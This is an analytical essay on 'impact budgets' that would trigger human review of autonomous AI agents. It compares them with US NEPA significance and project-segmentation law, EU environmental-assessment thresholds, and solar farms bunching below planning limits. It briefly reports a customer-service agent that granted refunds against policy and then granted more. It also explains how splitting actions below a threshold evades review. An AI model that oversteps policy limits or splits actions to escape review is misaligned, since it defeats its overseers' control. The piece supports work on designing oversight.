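# Impact budgets for autonomous AI agents: can measured impact trigger review?

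## What an impact budget is and what it must specify

An impact budget is a limit on how much an autonomous AI agent may change, spend or irreversibly commit before a person or an institution must review what it does. Impact means the difference an action makes to the world compared with a stated baseline. The agent works without asking anyone until its running total of impact reaches the limit, and then it must wait for review. Every version of the idea depends on someone being able to measure impact well enough to know when the total has reached the limit.

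Researchers and companies have not agreed on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. This excludes chatbots that only answer questions. An agent's autonomy depends on how much it decides for itself while pursuing a goal that a person has set. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, distinguishes autonomy from what the agent can access. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can do a lot of damage even if it follows a strict script.

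Consumers can already buy agents with a good deal of both. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they have come with a $20-a-month subscription since December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). This section uses a simpler example, a customer service agent that a shop allows to issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent because it calls for judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

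### Why people cannot review everything

IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. If a person had to approve each action in advance, an agent that takes several hundred steps an hour would occupy a supervisor almost full-time, and the shop would lose much of the benefit of automating its refunds. In Anthropic's data, people had some part in 87% of agents' actions on very simple tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision is generally more important.

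People also review less carefully the more prompts they approve, and eventually they stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this problem, known as approval fatigue, to the stream of prompts that users must approve to keep an agent working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action.

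People who stop approving each action may still be supervising. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they have changed how they supervise rather than become negligent. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity also names approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft argues for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. These companies all sell agents and gain from fewer interruptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks,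 although the file reports support the same conclusion.

Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and about half of them came from software engineering. Still, a person who reviewed the whole sample would spend almost all of their time on actions that someone could probably undo.

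### Thresholds, budgets and splitting

The alternative is a trigger, a test that software applies to each proposed action to determine whether it can proceed or must wait for a person to review it. The reviewer may still approve the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the agent must ask a human if its chance of success falls below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

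It matters whether "cost" in such a rule means the cost of the current action or everything the agent has spent so far. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500 and sends anything larger to a member of staff. This is a threshold, a level of impact at which a single action triggers review. The agent could then issue 40 refunds of $499, paying out $19,960 without any review, because each refund, taken alone, complies with the rule. If the shop also set a budget of $5,000 on the total, the agent would have to stop after ten refunds, at $4,990, because an eleventh would exceed the limit.

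Splitting means dividing one undertaking into parts that each stay under a threshold. It can be deliberate, as when a fraudster who knows about the cap makes forty refund claims instead of one, but much the same pattern can arise without a plan. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer service agent that granted one refund against company policy, saw a glowing review follow, and began granting refunds more freely. This is a vendor's anecdote, but the agent in it need not have intended to evade a limit. Both cases are hard to review because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes. A reviewer who examines only one of the forty claims, however carefully, can't tell from it that the other thirty-nine exist.

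Some designs limit each action but not the total. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer lists a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors and a full audit trail, but no cap on total refunds. Other designs have both kinds of limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) provides for review at predefined actions and also when costs accumulate. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by agents, checks each payment against a maximum per transaction and then against running totals for the day, week and month. It reserves the money in the same step as the check, so that two simultaneous requests cannot each pay out $499 from the same remaining $600. A budget can also cover things other than money. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes one for irreversible consequences.

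Another advantage of a budget is that the number of reviews depends on the total paid out. With a threshold, whoever is splitting refunds controls how many exceed $500, and therefore how many reviews take place. If the shop refunds $50,000 a day and each review releases another $5,000, staff will carry out about ten reviews a day, however the refunds are split.

### Seven questions

The shop has to settle seven things before anyone can enforce "a budget of $5,000" as a rule. So does anyone else who writes an impact trigger, whether in a statute or in software.

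| Question | One possible answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Money paid back to customers |
| Against what baseline? | The agent pays out nothing |
| In what unit? | US dollars |
| Added up across which actors? | Every copy of the agent that the shop runs |
| Over what period? | Any 24 hours |
| Measured by whom? | The shop's payment system |
| With what consequence? | Further refunds wait until a member of staff has checked the list |

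All of these answers are debatable. Counting only cash leaves out store credit and replacement goods, and an agent near its limit could switch to those. It also leaves out harms that cost the shop no money at the time, such as disclosing a customer's address by mistake or wrongly refusing a refund.

The baseline can change the measured impact more than anything else. Forty refunds of $499 have an impact of $19,960 compared with an agent that pays out nothing, but possibly none compared with what a careful human clerk would have paid, since all forty customers may have returned faulty goods. The clerk baseline is closer to what the shop cares about, but someone has to estimate what the clerk would have paid, because it doesn't appear on a bank statement.

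A budget needs a unit that can be added up across actions, as dollars can. Many of the scales now used for agent actions lack this property. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to factors such as reversibility and financial impact. Anthropic had its model score actions for risk from 1 to 10, and treats the scores as useful for comparison rather than as precise measurements. Either scale can support a threshold, with everything above a certain rating held. Neither is enough for a budget, because there is no particular reason to think that six actions with a score of 1 matter as much as one action with a score of 6.

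The aggregation rule sets which actors' payouts the shop adds together and over what period. If each copy of the agent has its own $5,000 budget, a shop that runs eight copies has a total budget of $40,000. A separate total for each customer would catch one person making forty claims but miss forty accomplices making one claim each. A budget that resets at midnight allows $4,990 at 11 p.m. and another $4,990 at 1 a.m. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this but still lets the agent pay out $149,700 over thirty days without a review, which is a good argument for the weekly and monthly totals in AESP.

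It matters who measures the impact, partly because an agent may miscount its own and partly because some parties can't add up an agent's actions. Anthropic processes individual actions for thousands of customers but has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session of work. It would struggle to cap the total refunds issued by a shop's agent, whereas the shop's payment system could do so easily.

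The shop must define the consequence just as carefully. If the reviewer sees only the eleventh refund, the budget achieves very little, because the pattern is in the other ten. The shop must also decide what happens to the total after approval. If every approval resets it to zero and staff approve out of habit, the budget only slows the agent down.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any trigger can send a harmless action to review (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). With a $500 cap on refunds, a $700 refund for a sofa that arrived broken has to wait for review, while a $300 refund to a fraudster goes out. Lowering the cap to $200 sends the fraudulent refund to review, but it also delays every honest refund between $200 and $500. Changing the cap reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a measure that better separates harmful actions from harmless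 ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the amount of review as a problem of minimising cost. Let *a* be the share of actions that go ahead without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors spread through later actions that nobody checked. The average cost per action is then

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

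When *h* is smaller than *c*, the cost is lowest at a* = (c − h)/(2βh), provided this is at most 1. If a review costs $3, an unreviewed refund causes $1 of expected harm and β is 1.5, the shop should let two thirds of its refunds through without review. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, it should review them all. This gives a sensible number of reviews, but it treats all actions as alike, so it doesn't help with the hard part, which is choosing the actions to review.

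Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured how hard it can be to set a threshold for review. He labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, used a language model to help score each one's risk from 0 to 100, and tested different thresholds. To catch every dangerous action, the system also had to send nearly 100% of the safe ones to review. Turan deliberately chose mostly difficult cases, so a threshold should work better on ordinary actions. The labels are also one person's judgment, and when he had a language model play three different reviewers, they agreed only moderately on what was risky.

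Turan also simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then tires. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The percentages mean little in themselves, because the simulation assumed this pattern of tiring and involved no human subjects. But if real reviewers tire in even roughly this way, a very low limit can lead to more missed dangerous actions as well as more false alarms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing or pausing agents or adding reviewers.

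### Impact and its proxies

The $500 cap and the $5,000 budget both measure money paid out, but the shop wants to limit the loss from refunds it should not have given. Money paid out is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the impact that matters. Proxies are often the only practical choice, and a decent one may work well until people learn about it. Large refunds might be a fair sign of fraud in the first month, but once fraudsters discover the cap and start asking for $499, the refunds above $500 will mostly be honest.

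Even a perfect measure of impact would not measure harm, because many large effects are welcome. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which discussed penalising AI systems for their impact on their surroundings, describes avoiding side effects (changes that the task did not require) as itself a proxy for avoiding negative externalities (harms to others). The difference between impact and harm is a more serious objection to banning high-impact actions than to reviewing them, because a reviewer can still approve the welcome ones, though with a delay.

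In environmental law and risk regulation, legislators and agencies have tied review to the size of an effect for decades, longer than anyone has in AI. Developers and companies in those fields have had as long to learn how to stay below the limit.

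## "Significant" effects in American environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to build, fund or permit before they decide. The full study, called an environmental impact statement, is required only for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". This trigger sets no numerical threshold, and agencies and courts have argued for more than fifty years about what "significantly" means. An agency can still approve a project that will do serious damage, provided it has examined the damage first.

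### Exclusions, assessments and impact statements

*Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) describes three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has already found normally have no significant effect. The agency checks that the action belongs to the class and that no "extraordinary circumstances" apply, and then proceeds. If no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study to answer that question. It then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or prepares a full impact statement.

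Exclusions make up about 95% of reviews, assessments less than 5% and impact statements less than 1%, according to an official estimate reported in 2014 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The estimate is rough because agencies do not routinely count their exclusions. They do count impact statements, and they completed only 232 from 2021 through 2024, according to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

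For about nineteen in twenty actions, officials hardly weigh significance. They match the action to an existing list. Judging significance is slow, because an agency that is unsure must do one study to find out whether it needs a larger one, and Congress allows a year for the smaller study. A software trigger that required this kind of judgment would also need a list to handle nearly everything else.

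An agency can also reach a finding of no significant impact by committing to measures that reduce the harm, such as moving a road away from a stream. Developers may therefore improve a project to stay below the threshold, and a count of full reviews does not measure this benefit. It is difficult, however, to distinguish these developers from those who have only split the same harm among smaller projects.

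### The 1978 definition

Agencies at first had only guidelines to follow. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to write binding regulations, and in 1978 the Council defined significance by context and intensity. Context meant the setting: a new junction might matter a great deal to a village and hardly at all to the state around it. Intensity meant the severity of the effects, and agencies had to consider ten factors when they judged it:

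- benefits as well as harms, since an effect could be significant even if it was good on balance
- public health and safety
- unique features of the area, such as wetlands, parks or prime farmland
- how controversial the effects were likely to be
- how uncertain the effects were, and whether they involved unknown risks
- whether the action would set a precedent for later actions with significant effects
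- whether it was related to other actions with small individual effects but significant combined ones
- damage to historic sites or to scientific and cultural resources
- harm to endangered species or their habitat
- a threatened breach of environmental law

The regulations gave these factors no weights and no common unit, so agencies could not add them up. An agency had to consider them and, if someone sued, defend its overall judgment in court. Because benefits counted, the definition covered impact in general rather than only harm.

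Under the factor on related actions, an agency could not avoid a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or by breaking it into small parts. The Council also told agencies to consider each action's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. It set no fixed period, so agencies and courts had to decide which actions to include.

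### How courts recognised splitting

American lawyers call splitting a project into parts "segmentation". The Supreme Court set out an early rule on it in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Sierra Club wanted the Interior Department to write one impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of four states, before allowing more mining there. The Court ruled against the group because the National Environmental Policy Act applies to proposals, and the department had never proposed a plan for the region. But the Court added that when several proposals with combined effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider them together. It left the agency a good deal of freedom to decide which proposals belonged together. The rule also leaves a gap, because the next part of a project is not pending until the developer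 applies for it.

The 1978 regulations named three kinds of action that belong in one review. Connected actions depend on one another, for example because one can't proceed without another or because they are parts of a larger action that justifies them. Cumulative actions have significant effects when taken together. Similar actions share a feature, such as timing or location, that makes it sensible to assess them jointly.

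Courts developed two tests for whether part of a project could stand alone. It should have independent utility, meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest, and it should have logical end points. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), a court allowed a separate review of a short subway line after planners had abandoned a longer one, partly because the short line passed both tests. The tests work less well on networks. In a case from the same year about widening a highway near Washington, the judges noted that every stretch of road helps traffic on many others. If that were enough to combine projects, no road project could count as independent.

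A pipeline is an easier case, as the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) shows. Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded the eastern leg of a line that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, laying new 30-inch pipe beside the old 24-inch pipe. It divided the work into four projects of about 130, 6.8, 40 and 7.9 miles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve such pipelines, reviewed each one separately. FERC did not consider the other three projects when it found that the 40-mile project would have no significant impact, although it had already approved one of them and applications for the other two were pending during the review.

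FERC argued that each project had its own customers and that no end point was more logical than another. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that on this reasoning FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. No gas entered or left the line between the new segments, so every customer used all of them. The company also acknowledged in its filings that the first project had made the 40-mile one much cheaper. The court held that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review and sent the case back.

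The figures in the case show why separate reviews can mislead. By the challengers' count, the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest, while all four projects together permanently deforested 628. The effects also interacted, so even an accurate estimate for one project would have depended on which others existed. The 130-mile project raised the line's capacity by 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The 40-mile project raised it by 636,000, almost six times as much per mile, because each new length of pipe adds more capacity as the system grows.

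Tennessee Gas said it had not planned a complete overhaul when it began. The court accepted that this might be true but still found a violation, because the connections had become clear by the time FERC reviewed the 40-mile project. If the rule had required proof of a plan to evade review, the court might not have found a violation.

But the court relied heavily on timing. It said the later projects might have counted as independent if the first had been in service for a decade. A later ruling, which JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything* discusses, called it "critical" that all the projects had been under construction or awaiting review at the same time. A developer could therefore get separate reviews by spacing out its applications, and neither decision set how long it would have to wait. The ruling against FERC also came after the company had finished building, too late to change the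 route. Brown (2014), one of the three judges in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, agreed in a concurrence that FERC had neglected cumulative effects but was wary of "backwards-looking segmentation review".

Neither test would serve as an impact budget. The shop's forty refunds would each count as independent, because each makes sense without the others. The independent utility test identifies the parts of a single undertaking, whereas the Council's rule on cumulative effects also covered unrelated actions, as a budget does.

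### Deadlines and deference

In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to make reviews faster. Agencies now have two years to complete an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and an applicant can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. An impact statement is limited to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, excluding appendices. Applicants may draft the documents themselves, but the agency must check them and remains responsible for their contents.

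The Supreme Court then reduced the role of judges. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin so that it could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. Nobody disputed that the line was meant to expand oil production (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, wrote an impact statement and approved the railway. The appeals court that had decided the pipeline case ruled that the Board should also have analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining.

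On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. It held that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, particularly if those projects lie outside its authority or other parties would start them. The project's own effects still count even when they occur far away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies' decisions about which effects to analyse.

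Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. In her view, the Board could not legally reject the railway on account of the oil it would carry, so it did not have to study the effects of that oil. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) prefers this reasoning and predicts that the majority's opinion will add to the confusion. Her approach gives a clear rule that an effect counts only if the reviewer has the power to act on it. This works only if someone else reviews the remaining effects. Kranz and Perls object that both opinions assume other agencies will examine the drilling and refining, even as the government exempts more projects from review.

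The ruling did not abolish the doctrine on related projects. *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points to an exception for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place". Another post there, *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025), argues that a federal oil lease and the drilling that follows may still qualify, because the drilling depends on the lease and one or two agencies control both. The four pipeline projects seem to fit too, since they were parts of one line and FERC had authority over all of them. But FERC considered them separate, and a court today would have to give that view more weight than the judges did in 2014.

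Agencies may still study separate projects if they choose. But when the Interior Department approved the expansion of a coal mine in Montana in June 2025, its impact statement cited the ruling as a reason it need not analyse the burning of the coal, which was bound for Japan and South Korea.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case changed. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says it broke little new ground. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, counts it as environmentalists' sixth significant Supreme Court defeat in four years. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that nobody challenging an agency under NEPA has ever won in the Supreme Court, and says the decision is new in clearly rejecting lower courts' strictness. If Cato is right, the change will be greatest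 in the courts that had enforced the rule against segmentation.

### No government-wide definition

President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the order, and it withdrew its regulations that spring. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. The Council had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response. The United States now has no government-wide definition of a significant effect, and each agency writes its own.

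Many agencies have followed a template that the Council circulated in April 2025. Under this template, agencies consider the affected area and then six factors: short- and long-term effects, benefits and harms, public health and safety, economic effects such as employment, the quality of life of the American people, and breaches of environmental law. Martin and Perls note that the template drops the explicit ban on segmentation, along with the factors for uncertain effects, unique places and precedent.

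The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, finalized its own rules on 24 February 2026 and moved most of the details into a handbook that it can change more quickly. It says its criteria for significance are deliberately general. The table compares its approach with the Council's original regulations.

| Question | Council, 1978 | Interior, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Direct, indirect and cumulative effects | Reasonably foreseeable effects with a reasonably close causal link to the action |
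| Against what baseline? | The future without the action | Present conditions; comparison with no action is optional |
| In what unit? | None; officials weigh ten factors | None; officials weigh more general factors |
| Added up across which actors? | Anyone affecting the same environment | Federal agencies, for connected actions; others are optional |
| Over what period? | Past, present and foreseeable future | No fixed period; projects separate in time are optional |
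| Measured by whom? | The agency or a contractor it chose | The agency, or the applicant with the agency checking |
| With what consequence? | An impact statement before the decision | The same, with a two-year deadline |

The change of baseline alters which effects are counted. If a developer wants to fell a young forest, a comparison with present conditions counts the trees standing today, while a comparison with a future without the project also counts the growth that felling would prevent. Interior also lets officials set benefits against harms to the same resource when they judge significance. A project that destroyed one wetland and created another could therefore be judged to have a small net effect, although the total change would be large.

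On project splitting, Interior has largely restored the 1978 idea of connected actions, limited to federal actions, but has dropped cumulative effects as a separate category. Dependent parts of one project should still go into the same review, but small independent projects are less likely to be reviewed together, even when their combined effects are significant.

Interior's bureaus may also approve a large action if they show that an exclusion covers each of its parts. The department argues that it would be artificial to break up a project just to use the exclusions one at a time. Parts that are insignificant individually can be significant together, and the only safeguard against this is that officials must still check the whole action for extraordinary circumstances. Interior has deleted the word "cumulative" from the list of circumstances used in that check, calling the word unnecessary.

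### Delay and the case for judgment

Critics say that vague duties have made reviews long and slow. Wedeking (2025), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, cites a Council survey of 656 impact statements from 2013 to 2018, which averaged 661 pages. Only 7% met the 150-page limit then in the regulations. He blames agencies' attempts to make their documents "litigation-proof". Impact statements took 4.1 years on average between 2010 and 2024. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction, Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier cite an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of reviews and lawsuits. Driggs and Thomas represented a mining association in *Seven County*, and one extreme case is weak evidence of typical delays, but the averages are hard to dismiss.

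Defenders reply that reviews were already getting faster. The median impact statement took 3.5 years in 2013–2016, 3.1 in 2017–2020 and 2.4 in 2021–2024. The Department of the Interior answers that agencies also completed far fewer statements, falling from 621 to 436 to 232 over the same periods, and that Congress gave them extra money towards the end. Both points are fair, and even the latest median exceeds the two-year deadline. Kranz and Perls cite research by David Adelman and colleagues which found that long delays are rare and often result from understaffed agencies and inconsistent, overlapping standards. The new deadlines alone would then be a poor remedy, especially if agencies lose staff.

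Most of these figures describe what happens after review is triggered. They show that impact statements are slow, but not that the word "significant" selects the wrong projects. The stronger evidence against the word is that its definition has changed repeatedly. The Council deleted the definition in 2020 and restored a version with eight factors in 2024, and the template later replaced those with six. Officials have also had trouble applying the factors consistently. Interior removed "highly controversial" effects from its list of extraordinary circumstances because people kept mistaking opposition to a project for scientific disagreement about its effects.

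A numerical threshold can catch a project that has been split into parts, as long as it applies to their total. In the pipeline case, the judges could see that all four projects formed one line. A rule requiring full review for any pipeline of 50 miles or more would have missed three of the four if it applied to each separately, but it would have caught them all if it applied to their combined length of about 185 miles. Judgment has a clearer advantage with effects that no single unit captures, such as damage to a rare habitat or a risk that nobody yet understands.

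The Council's template does encourage agencies to set one numerical threshold, a dollar amount below which they presume that an action is not "major", so that NEPA would not apply. Officials could check a dollar figure in minutes, and there would be less room for legal dispute. But a cheap project can still drain a rare wetland, and a developer who knows the threshold can divide the spending to stay below it.

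## Size thresholds and project splitting in European environmental law

European law has combined numerical thresholds with official judgment since 1985. The current version is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), known as the Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive and revised in 2014. It requires member states to assess any project likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving it. The directive defines "significant" no more precisely than American law does, but it lists types of project, many with a size threshold. For the largest projects, officials only have to check the list to decide whether an assessment is required.

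### Two lists and a set of criteria

Annex I of the directive lists projects that always need a full assessment. Motorways and nuclear power stations need one whatever their size. Many other projects need one only above a limit, for example:

- a quarry or open-cast mine of more than 25 hectares
- a pig farm with more than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kg
- a new road with at least four lanes and a continuous length of 10 km or more
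- a gas, oil or chemical pipeline more than 800 mm in diameter and more than 40 km long

These figures are proxies for a project's effects. A developer can use them to work out before buying land whether a project will need an assessment, but they put a 26-hectare quarry on poor farmland above the limit and a 24-hectare quarry on a rare wetland below it. When a limit combines two measurements, a developer can avoid it by staying under either one. The new pipe in the American segmentation case was 30 inches (762 mm) wide, so in Europe it would have stayed out of Annex I at any length.

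Annex II lists projects that may need an assessment, including wind farms, shopping centres, ski lifts and smaller quarries. Each state decides which of them do, a step called screening. It can examine projects one at a time, set its own thresholds, or do both. Since 2014 the directive has expressly allowed states to exempt projects below one threshold from screening and to require assessment above another. Officials then screen only the projects in between. *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), which the law firm Fieldfisher Ireland wrote for Ireland's planning regulator, calls this a traffic-light approach.

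Annex III lists the screening criteria. They cover the project (including the size of "the whole project", its waste and its accident risks), the sensitivity of the location, and the likely impact, including its probability, duration and reversibility. Officials must also consider how the effects accumulate with those of other existing or approved projects. States must take the same criteria into account when they set thresholds, so a court can examine the threshold as well as the decision on a particular project.

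| Question | Annex I threshold | Screening under Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | None directly; size stands in for them | Effects on people, wildlife, land, water, air, climate, property and heritage |
| Against what baseline? | No project; for an extension, the existing project | The existing environment and approved land uses |
| In what unit? | Hectares, tonnes, kilometres, pigs and others | None; officials weigh the criteria |
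| Added up across which actors? | None; each project stands alone | Anyone with an existing or approved project nearby |
| Over what period? | None, though some limits are daily or yearly rates | No fixed period |
| Measured by whom? | The developer, with the authority checking | The authority, using the developer's information |
| With what consequence? | A full assessment before consent | A full assessment, or published reasons for not requiring one |

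Even the Annex I limits would not make a budget, because nobody can add 20 hectares of quarry to 2,000 pigs.

### How the courts limited thresholds

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on national thresholds in *Kraaijeveld* (1996). Dutch law required an assessment only for dykes above a certain length and cross-section. A plan to strengthen a dyke without an assessment threatened a firm's access to the waterways where it worked. The Court held that a state may not set a threshold so high that, in practice, every dyke escapes assessment, unless all the excluded dykes, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects.

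This test judges a threshold by the combined impact of all the projects it exempts, even though officials apply the threshold to one dyke at a time. A shop could test its $500 refund cap the same way, by adding up the refunds below $500 and asking whether it would mind losing that much.

In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court went further and upheld two objections to Ireland's size limits for intensive farming on uncultivated land, new forests, land reclamation, and peat extraction, where the limit was 50 hectares. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, argued that Ireland had never assessed a peat project although it kept losing peatland, according to Green News' *Commission tackles Ireland on peat extraction problems*. The environmental news site edie reports the first objection as being that limits based only on size ignore location, and even a small project can do serious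 damage in a sensitive place. The second was that such limits ignore cumulative effects, which allows developers to avoid assessment by splitting their projects.

The European Court of Justice said that all projects of a certain type might then escape assessment "when, taken together, they are likely to have significant effects". That wording applies whether or not anyone intends to avoid assessment. If one company divided a bog into ten plots of 49 hectares, or ten neighbours each dug 49 hectares independently, 490 hectares of bog would go without an assessment.

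In *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008), an environmental group went to court after Madrid divided the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into separate projects. The Court of Justice ruled that the directive covers improvements to urban roads and that a city can't avoid it by dividing up the work. It left the Spanish court to apply this to the facts.

The Court does allow some projects to be divided, however. In 2013 Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied for four permits to explore for oil and gas in adjacent parts of the Adriatic Sea. The Debrecen Sun reported that each area was just under 750 km², the limit for one permit under Italian law. Together they covered nearly 3,000 km². The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-110/20 Regione Puglia* (2022) allows a state to grant adjacent permits to one company if it gives other companies fair access and assesses the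 projects' cumulative effect. The Italian authorities had already considered the four projects' combined effects and found them acceptable.

The division was open and made little difference to the environmental review, because officials had looked at the total. But it weakened the 750 km² limit, since one company could hold four times the area the law allows for a permit. Stangl suggests in *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive* that Europe's climate targets might justify stricter rules for fossil fuel projects.

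### When two developments are one project

A ban on splitting projects is hard to apply unless someone can say what the whole project is. British courts decided three well-known cases on this question while the United Kingdom was still in the EU. The courts use a test from 1991, which asks whether the developments are really "integral parts of an inevitably more substantial development".

In *Burridge* (2013), a developer wanted to build one plant to make gas from biomass and another, about a kilometre away, to burn the gas for heat and power. An underground pipe would carry the gas between them. The Court of Appeal held that the two plants were one project.

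*Larkfleet* (2014) concerned a new road near the town of Grantham and a planned extension of the town, with about 3,700 homes, that the road would serve. The High Court held that these were two projects. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* gives its reasons. The applicants were different, one a highway authority and the other a private developer, and the town needed the road whether or not anyone built the houses. Each project was also large enough to need its own assessment, so treating them separately did not let either avoid one. The Court of Appeal agreed. Hawkins, a writer at the legal information service Lexis PSL, notes that the court ruled that two projects do not become one because they have a combined effect on the environment. The authority must still assess that combined effect for each project.

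In *Wingfield* (2019), a council had approved up to 370 homes next to a site where it had approved another development the year before. The High Court considered four factors:

- whether the same person owned or promoted both sites
- whether the same committee decided both applications on the same day, using linked reports
- whether one development could function without the other
- whether each was justified on its own merits

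It found that there were two projects. The Canterbury homes did not depend on their neighbours in the way that the power plant in *Burridge* depended on its gas supply.

Physical dependence explains much of the difference between the three results, and asking whether a development can stand alone is close to the American test of independent utility. But the judges in *Wingfield* left most of the decision to the council. They would intervene only if its view was irrational or it had made some other legal error, so two councils could lawfully reach opposite decisions on similar facts. Lawrence, in *When two become one*, calls such decisions easy to explain but difficult to predict.

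Developers can also influence some of the factors. Lawrence, a barrister, advises them to consider the risk of an assessment before they buy several nearby sites or submit separate applications around the same time. A developer who wanted to avoid an assessment could therefore use two companies and, as in America, space out the applications, though a gas pipe would be much harder to disguise.

### Bunching below a limit

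If developers design their projects to avoid a threshold, many projects should be just below it and few just above. The clearest figures come from English solar farms, although the limit there applies to planning consent rather than environmental assessment. Until the end of 2025, a solar farm of more than 50 megawatts (MW) needed consent from a government minister, while a local council could approve a smaller one.

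In December 2024 the trade body Solar Energy UK counted 174 English solar farms, built or planned, with a capacity of 49.9 MW, and none between 50 and 99.9 MW (*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms*, 2024). Solar Energy UK wanted a higher limit, but analysts at the property firm Savills, writing in IPE Real Assets, found the same gap. Of 1,844 solar projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024, only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW.

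Developers had a strong incentive to avoid ministerial consent. Frankham's *6 months on* (2026), published by a planning consultancy, estimates that this consent took three to four and a half years and cost £2–5 million for a 225-hectare farm. A council that approves the same farm at the first attempt takes 12–18 months and charges about £428,000, which excludes the developer's other costs.

The government raised the limit to 100 MW on 31 December 2025. Frankham lists seven medium-sized schemes that developers were pursuing about six months later, and five of them are between 98 and 100 MW. The sample is small, and two of the five started under the old national procedure, but the cluster of projects near the limit seems to have moved up with it.

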